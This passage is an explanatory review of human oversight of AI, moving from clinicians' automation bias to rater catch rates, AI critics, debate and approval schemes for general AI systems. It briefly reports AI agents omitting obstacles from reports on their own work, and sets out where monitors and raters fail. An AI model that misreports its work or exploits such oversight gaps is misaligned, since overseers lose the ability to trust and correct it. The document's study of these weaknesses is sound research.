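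Changing the input can reveal causes of a mistake that the text does not. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers a short function would return. It answered 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the names had apparently caused it.

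Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI predict which input changes would alter the model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. An investigation that edits the input costs roughly one or two dollars, which is affordable for an audit, but someone first has to notice that the behaviour needs explaining.

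### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be more useful for learning than for single decisions. If an AI is much better than people at a task and can convey the patterns it has found, people might use them in later work. An overseer who knew those patterns could also understand more of the AI's answers.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another version of the program could learn it from examples and if it seemed to add something not already found in human games. Four grandmasters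 tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The experiment had four players and no comparison group, so practice or chance could explain some of the improvement. It tested only whether the players could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could recognise its mistakes. But the grandmasters learned from moves and positions instead of a written explanation, which suggests that experts can learn ideas from a machine even when nobody has put those ideas into words.

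Chess made this unusually easy. The rules are exact, and everything relevant is on the board. The researchers could generate as many examples as they needed, and a computer can play out the alternatives from any position. They could also reasonably treat AlphaZero's moves as correct, because it plays better than any person. Formal mathematics shares some of these advantages, since a computer can check a proof.

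Medicine offers few good settings for testing whether people can learn from a model's cues. A doctor cannot see how the same illness would have gone under a different treatment, and the record may lack the facts that matter. Image reading comes closest, because hospitals hold large archives of scans with known outcomes. Researchers could teach radiologists a cue that a model uses, then test on scans from other hospitals whether it helps them find cancers. They would first have to identify the cue, which Gichoya's team could not do for models that detect race. They would also have to show that the cue was a sign of disease. A shortcut such as the chest drain would be easy to teach, but radiologists who learned it would only copy the model's mistakes.

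## Ways of working that keep human judgement independent

If explaining an AI's answer does little to help clinicians catch its mistakes, a hospital can instead change how they work with it. It can control when they see the answer, warn them about doubtful cases, make them pause before deciding, or plant known errors in their workload. Researchers have tested each of these measures in experiments, though often with students or online volunteers. Two other measures, regular work without AI and audits of unaided performance, are still mostly proposals.

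### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

A physician who has just read that a patient probably has a blood clot in the lung can no longer assess the case as if they hadn't. Psychologists call this effect of early information on later judgements anchoring. If the physician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot have influenced it, and any disagreement is on record. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases used earlier, the clinician working alone was right in 60 of the 75 cases that the AI got wrong. Recording opinions first would at least preserve a record of those 60 right answers.

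A physician who answers first still has to decide whether to keep that answer. People in the datasets that Berger's team analysed also answered first, and they were poor at judging when to keep their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who had already rated a mammogram sometimes changed the rating because they trusted the AI more than themselves. That trust was also the main reason when they changed only how confident they felt.

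Amoei and colleagues propose that when a clinician and a model disagree, an independent second clinician should review the case, so that neither answer is accepted by default. In their example, the clinician and the model would disagree in at least 140 of 1,000 cases, so the second clinician would have to read about one case in seven. If the second clinician were always right, the procedure would miss only the cases where the first clinician and the model had made the same mistake. Nobody has tested the full procedure in a hospital.

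In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if physicians consult the model before or after writing their own answers. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six of the written cases from Goh's trial, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. One group of 27 could read the model's answers before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the model along with the case, and could then revise them. The model could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both.

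The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's output and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's output first scored 85%. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant (3.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

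This does not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The model alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who deferred to it would have done well. The researchers did not plant any errors, and we cannot tell from the scores which order would help physicians catch them. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case. This difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds.

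The physician can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases, 29 in which the model answered first and 29 in which it answered second. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. It sometimes followed the physician's answers even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A physician who then saw their own diagnosis on the model's list could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

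The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the 3% is hard to interpret. Physicians in that group had read the model's list before writing their own, so we might expect more overlap, not less. But the risk of either influencing the other is easy to avoid. The software can run the model on the case alone and hide its answer until the physician has recorded an opinion.

### Warning lights for doubtful answers

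Physicians do not have time to check every answer thoroughly. A cue that identified the doubtful ones would let them focus on those.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a cue on 72 physicians who had been through AI training. As in Qazi's first trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The model this time was ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

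According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry of the same name, written before the trial began, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

The planted errors in Qazi's first trial had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models. Physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we cannot tell which one helped. We also cannot tell from the overall score how well physicians rejected bad advice and how well they accepted good advice.

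The cue can be wrong too. Suppose a physician catches 60% of a model's mistakes without any cue, 80% of those with a red light and 30% of those with a green one. If the cue turns red for a share *s* of the mistakes, the physician's overall catch rate is

0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)

This exceeds 60% only if *s* is above 0.6. With a cue that spotted fewer than 60% of the mistakes, this physician would do worse than with no cue, because a green light on a wrong answer is another reason to accept it.

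Such a cue would probably catch fewer mistakes in practice than the trial suggests. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a strong model may easily detect an error that it would not have made. A model's natural mistakes are the ones it rated as likely, and Zöller's team found that language models tend to agree with each other even when they are wrong. However, the planned rule for a green light was strict, so most mistakes would presumably have shown orange, which still signals the physician to be careful. A trial with the model's own mistakes would show how much the cue helps in practice.

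### Making people stop and think

Some people accept an AI's answer because they never think the problem through. A cognitive forcing function makes quick acceptance harder by imposing a step at the moment of decision, such as a delay, a checklist or a requirement to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these steps with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

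| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but participants would still have done much better on those meals without AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

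Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% of the time with a forcing step. With a forcing step, they also followed wrong suggestions less often (48% of the time instead of 64%). This 16-point drop is larger than the loss of about five points when the AI was right, so the forcing step did more than make participants generally more suspicious.

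Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its mistakes. A hospital that chose software based on clinicians' preferences might therefore pick the less safe version. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing steps significantly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

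*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) seems to contradict this result. In this study, 145 medical students took a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Another 46 students had no seminar. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed a set of test cases. When a patient had two conditions, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. In both groups, 45% found an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one.

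But Sherbino and colleagues taught students to stop and think, whereas Buçinca's team designed software that made people do it. The students had to remember the technique weeks later and notice when they needed it. They also had no AI to rely on. The trial was not randomised and was likely to detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the seminar. Still, the review *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) also concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors. It found small but consistent benefits from helping them reorganise their medical knowledge.

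A hospital that wants clinicians to reflect should therefore build a reflection step into the software instead of relying on a course. Even that may not work for clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from an AI's advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

### Planting known cases among rare ones

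People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the laboratory search by Wolfe and colleagues showed. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it may also affect overseers looking for an AI's rare mistakes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies that found the effect in baggage X-rays, mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and road hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

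Most of the obvious ways to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including delaying the response and showing half of the items at a time. Using eye tracking to tell people which areas they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough, so instructing radiologists to search the whole image may achieve little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven changes and only one helped people find more rare targets. In that one, the team inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and told people whether they had answered correctly, but false alarms also rose.

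Airports already do something similar. Software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must get more training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

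In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays to the 250 ordinary ones. In one version, all 50 contained a T and were spread throughout the task. In the other, they came in a single block and half contained a T.

Both versions showed the students the right answer after each added display. Both also raised the share of real Ts the students found, while false alarms stayed below about 2%.

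The planted targets had to resemble the real ones to help much. When students searched for a T or an O, planting mostly one letter helped them find mainly that letter. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items rather than making them inspect more of the display. A hospital would therefore have to plant mistakes like those its AI makes. It could plant small cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, but not the effects of a shortcut that nobody has discovered.

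In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their participants, who were not radiologists, looked for letters in one experiment and for fuzzy ovals resembling tumours in another. Targets appeared in 4% of images with two readers and in 44% with one reader and planted cases. In the experiment with ovals, planted cases raised both hits and false alarms. Participants said yes more readily but were no better at telling targets from harmless spots (*d′* stayed about the same). Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

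Each experiment began with only 14 readers. Chen and Howe also describe two studies, one of professionals who screen cervical cells and one of airport screeners, in which bursts of frequent targets did raise *d′*. But the benefit fades within a few dozen cases, so a hospital would have to repeat the bursts often.

These experiments all planted targets for people to find, rather than wrong AI outputs for them to correct. But planting AI errors would help measure how often people catch them, even if it did not make people more vigilant. By the earlier estimate, fewer than two women in 1,000 have a cancer that the AI scores low, so a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms would see about eight. Planting 50 more would add 1% to the workload. If the radiologist caught 30 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take 14 points. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem,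 though 50 cases in 5,000 are probably too few to make errors feel common.

### Letting software decide who reads a case

Clinicians often misjudge when to trust an AI, so learned deferral has software make that decision instead. Developers collect past cases with the AI's score, an unaided clinician's answer and the true result, then work out whether the AI or the clinician was more reliable at each score. The software assigns each new case to whichever was more reliable at that score. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Dvijotham and colleagues trained an AI system to defer to clinicians in this way.

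Here is an invented example:

| AI's score | Share of cases | AI's error rate | Clinician's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low or very high | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| In between | 20% | 30% | 15% |

The AI alone would be wrong in 6.8% of all cases and the clinician alone in 7.0%. If the AI decided the cases with extreme scores and the clinician decided the rest, the error rate would be 3.8% and the clinician would have only a fifth of the work. Agarwal's team recommended a similar division of labour for chest X-rays.

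Developers can also train the AI with the division of labour in mind. Everett and colleagues describe a study by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who built a model to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it to be strongest where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to ask a pathologist.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the cases the AI decides. In the example, eight mistakes in every 1,000 cases would reach patients unchecked. An AI that is confident when it is wrong would be especially dangerous. The model that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them might give a very low score to every untreated patient, and the software would never send those patients to a clinician. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

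The rule also depends on clinicians staying as accurate as they were in the old data. If their error rate on the middle scores doubled to 30%, the combined error rate would rise to 6.8%, no better than the AI alone. The hospital would notice only if it kept measuring how accurate clinicians are without AI.

### Practising and testing without AI

The evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI is mixed, but *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The simplest safeguard would be for doctors to work regularly with the AI switched off. Doctors in the Japanese colonoscopy study did this and showed no decline, but the study did not compare them with doctors who used AI all the time, so it cannot show that alternating protected them.

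When doctors work without a useful AI, some patients get worse care. If AI helps as much as it did in the colonoscopy trials, a hospital that switched it off for 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies would expect to find adenomas in about eight fewer patients.

For images and written cases, a hospital can largely avoid this drawback by having clinicians record an opinion before they see the AI's. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets a record of unaided performance that it can compare with later test results. This works only if clinicians take the first opinion seriously. Someone who knows they will see the AI's answer next may try less hard than someone working alone, and the record would then understate their ability.

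A single doctor's decline can take years to detect, so a hospital would have to pool results across doctors or test them all on a fixed set of cases. Doctors could do better on the test than they do at work, as the radiologists in Evans's study did.

Amoei and colleagues propose repeating their paired-error audit on samples of cases from practice, partly because clinicians may learn to defer to the model. They also propose giving named people the power to pause the system and running a new audit after every major update. These are sensible precautions, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce harm to patients.

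### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals may be tempted to use a cheaper measure, the share of AI recommendations that clinicians reject. The software records it automatically, and nobody has to establish the right answer. But the same override rate can come from very different overseers. Suppose two clinicians each review 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong in 75 of them:

| | First clinician | Second clinician |
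|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes corrected | 60 | 15 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 19 | 64 |
| Override rate | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Errors left after review | 34 | 124 |

The first clinician removes more than half of the AI's errors, while the second leaves more errors than there would have been with no review. Both override the AI slightly more often than it is wrong, which might reassure a manager.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Singh and colleagues argue that clinicians override for at least five reasons, whereas people usually take such figures as a sign of bad alerts or tired clinicians. Clinicians may know something about the patient that the system does not, disagree with its judgement, lack the time to act, have to follow a local protocol, or feel unable to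 carry out the recommendation.

Acceptance is just as ambiguous. In an example from Singh and colleagues, three clinicians see an AI recommend a suitable drug for a patient with heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The third accepts because they accept 95% of what the system recommends. The log shows two acceptances and one override, but only the first clinician checked whether the advice was right for the patient.

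Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that has deployed such a system, want to infer clinicians' reasons for overriding the AI from patterns in the overrides, and use them to improve it. They have not yet reported whether this works. A hospital that only wants to know whether its overseers catch mistakes can find out more directly by planting known errors and checking a random sample of the recommendations clinicians accepted.

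## What this implies for oversight of general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems also depend on people to catch mistakes, often in work that is harder to check than a mammogram. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles a medical reader study. Paid raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web judged the same sentences. The researchers scored both against the verdicts of a more reliable group of raters.

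The AI was right 87.7% of the time, a single rater 75.1% and a majority vote of several raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

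Hiding the AI's verdict seems to have helped raters catch its mistakes. When the AI was wrong about one of these difficult sentences, raters with no help were right 61.5% of the time, and raters who saw only the quotations were right 64.0% of the time. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than those with no help, although they did best when the AI was right. The medical equivalent of showing only the quotations might be software that finds similar scans with known outcomes but hides its own diagnosis.

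Some of the improvement may not carry over to other settings. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, and some of the raters who saw the quotations had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate. The figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, which no rater would review under this arrangement.

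### Training on human ratings

Many developers use ratings like these to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes several answers to a question and raters score or rank them. A second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

Raters don't need to catch every mistake for training on their approval to work. Suppose they approve 90% of correct answers and 60% of answers with a certain kind of mistake. They catch only 40% of those mistakes, but training still discourages them because correct answers earn more approval. If raters approve 95% of answers that contain a convincing invented detail, however, training will encourage invented details. Training discourages a kind of mistake only when its catch rate is higher than the false override rate, the share of correct answers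 that raters reject (10% in this example). The average catch rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one kind of mistake is too low.

People can catch some kinds of mistake much more often than others. Sossavi's second readers removed false marks on coarse calcium deposits three times as often as those on benign masses. Nobody was training that AI on the readers' decisions, but if someone had been, its remaining false marks would probably have shifted towards masses.

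There is direct evidence that mistakes get past the people who rate training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model, CriticGPT, to find errors. It found hundreds in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

Jain's 91.3% is the best measured result for combining raters with an AI, and two later studies that Jain also helped to lead did not match its gain over the AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on general knowledge, long texts and deception. People combined with the model GPT-5-mini reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

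Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings on 3,957 items, many of them similar to real safety work, such as judging whether a model is lying or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Each answer came from a vote of three raters. Some groups saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet. Others worked through a version of the task that Gemini had split into parts and mostly filled in. The first of the table's two results columns is calculated from the reported totals and changes.

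| Model | Help shown to raters | Raters right when the model was right | Raters right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | None | 76% | 37% |
| Sonnet | Three candidate answers | 84% | 21% |
| Gemini | None | 78% | 36% |
| Gemini | Task split into parts | 89% | 22% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it. But the share of the model's mistakes on which raters were right fell by about 40%. The Nottingham readers' sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell by a similar proportion. Shi and colleagues did not randomise raters between the conditions, so other differences could have contributed.

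Deference to the AI may not be the whole explanation. The three candidate answers appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one was the model's top answer. In a lie-detection task, when the top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. The wrong answer presumably came with a more convincing argument.

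Splitting a task into parts did not help people detect deception in Xu's experiment, perhaps because the parts were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being honest.

### AI-written critiques

A developer can also give the reviewer a second AI, or another copy of the same one, to critique the answer. The critic lists possible flaws, usually with quotations, and the reviewer decides which criticisms are valid. This method assumes that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find it, and that the critic mentions the flaws that matter.

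Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When someone had written a summary to be deliberately misleading, they also found the planted flaw 50% more often. However, the researchers found no clear sign that larger models were better at describing all the flaws they could detect.

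McAleese's team applied the idea to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, but CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than they did. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

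Like Sossavi's second readers, these reviewers were better at removing false alarms than at finding what the AI missed. Removing false alarms is useful, but this pattern means the catch rate depends mostly on the critic.

The best AI critics now catch many errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a person checking the combined list might face many of them.

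The Nottingham results suggest how good a critic needs to be. Suppose a reviewer finds 71% of mistakes alone but only 39% of those that the critic fails to mention, as the readers did with the missed cancers. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts every correct criticism. A critic that named 71% of the mistakes would raise the reviewer's catch rate to about 82%. A critic that named 30% would lower it to about 57%, because the reviewer would lose more catches among the unmentioned mistakes than they gained among the named ones. With these figures, a critic has to name just over half of the mistakes before it helps.

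All seven errors that no system caught in Litvak's experiment were omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. AI agents can also omit information from reports on their own work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A person who reads only the agent's report has no false statement to catch, just as a radiologist has no mark to question when the AI misses a cancer. The log of the agent's actions may show that the file was missing, but the person would need a reason to check it.

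### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A critic is least useful where it shares the blind spots of the model it is checking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens. They started from a measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both parties are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail on the same questions. In the invented hospital audit used earlier, the clinician and the model agreed in 86.0% of cases, compared with 84.4% expected by chance, so their error consistency is about 0.10. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model assigns to each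 answer.

By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right more often, at 51% compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

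Those models are now old, but Shi's newer data support the same conclusion. Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41. Zöller's team found a similar pattern in medical diagnosis. Using a critic from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent check. Human reviewers can still contribute, but only if they keep looking for problems the critic did not mention.

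### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The scheme assumes that the judge will recognise a mistake they would have missed on their own when one of the AIs points it out, and will not be fooled equally often by false accusations.

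*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result with human judges. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could not read. The AIs arguing for the answers could read it, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive and fell when a single adviser was more persuasive.

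These judges lacked information that a genuine quotation could supply. A lack of expertise is harder to make up for. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific developments, with no hidden text. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

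This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. For a group that size, the confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so even changing answers at random would have improved its score. The group with a single adviser did not have this advantage. Combining several judges in a weighted vote gave a higher final accuracy of 65.3%.

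Debate may be better at preventing harm than at adding knowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after hearing from a single adviser. Jain's team also showed raters the case for both verdicts. This did not mislead them when the AI was wrong or help them when it was right. They may simply have ignored the long text.

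In the chest X-ray study by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was somewhere that doctors often overlook. In a debate, an opposing AI could tell the doctor to look there. But if both debaters are copies of a model that overlooks the same area, neither will mention it. Because a diagnosis has many possible answers, both debaters may also argue for wrong ones, and then the debate cannot produce the correct diagnosis.

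### Less expert supervisors, graded by experts

One way to test oversight of systems that know more than their supervisors is to choose a task that experts can grade but the supervisors cannot do well. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual set-up, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. Non-experts supervise the model with the help of some technique, and researchers compare the result with what expert supervision achieves.

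This is a reader study for oversight techniques. It relies on the assumption that people catch the same share of an AI's mistakes when nobody knows the answer as they do when experts know it.

The best-known success is a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The paper suggests a less encouraging explanation for the original result, which is that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

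That strategy can work well without anyone evaluating the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model is right 75% of the time both on those questions and on the rest. The person will be right on 30% + 70% × 75%, or 82.5%, of the questions, compared with 75% for the model alone. The benefit disappears if the next version of the model correctly answers every question the person can. Radiologists made the same kind of contribution in Agarwal's experiment, where they were more accurate when they had patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have.

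Recchia's team then ran its own experiments with people who lacked expertise in the subject, telling them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another experiment, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. A hospital that asks doctors to look up an AI's diagnosis should therefore not assume that the search will expose a mistake.

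### Approving an AI's actions

AI agents can send messages, change files and spend money. In an approval scheme, the agent proposes an action and proceeds only if a person accepts it. An organisation can also require approval for an AI's decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan. The scheme depends on the person noticing the rare dangerous proposal among many harmless ones. If dangerous actions do serious damage, the break-even condition allows many mistaken refusals, but people who often block useful work may come under pressure to refuse less.

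Shi's data on plans for AI agents provide the closest measurement. Without help, groups of three raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With the two kinds of AI help, that share fell to 81.2% and 84.9%, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The raters may have become more willing to call any plan safe, much as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study became more reluctant to recall women for tests.

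Even the 89.7% probably overstates what one person would achieve at work. It came from a vote, which can correct one rater's lapse, and from a test with more unsafe plans than a well-behaved agent would propose. In Evans's study, the share of cancers that radiologists missed was two and a half times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. If the miss rate rose by the same factor here, about a quarter of unsafe plans would get through.

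### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

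Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For some systems that identify people from a distance, it requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. This should help, though two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

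Ben Green had already criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies can then make things worse by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and suppliers blame the person in charge of checking. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

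Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. The medical evidence supports requiring proof that oversight works. Even the least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions, so human oversight is not always futile. But the evidence gives no reason to assume that a person's presence makes a system safe.

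### Where general AI is harder to check than medical AI

The clinicians in these studies could do the task themselves, and their own judgement gave the right answer in many of the cases the AI got wrong, even if they did not always stick to it. A general system, however, may be far better than its overseer. In Xu's study, where the model was well ahead of the raters, the raters were right on less than a third of the questions it missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four oversight games in which every method worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate held up best. Medical catch rates therefore probably overstate how often people would catch the mistakes of systems that far outperform them.

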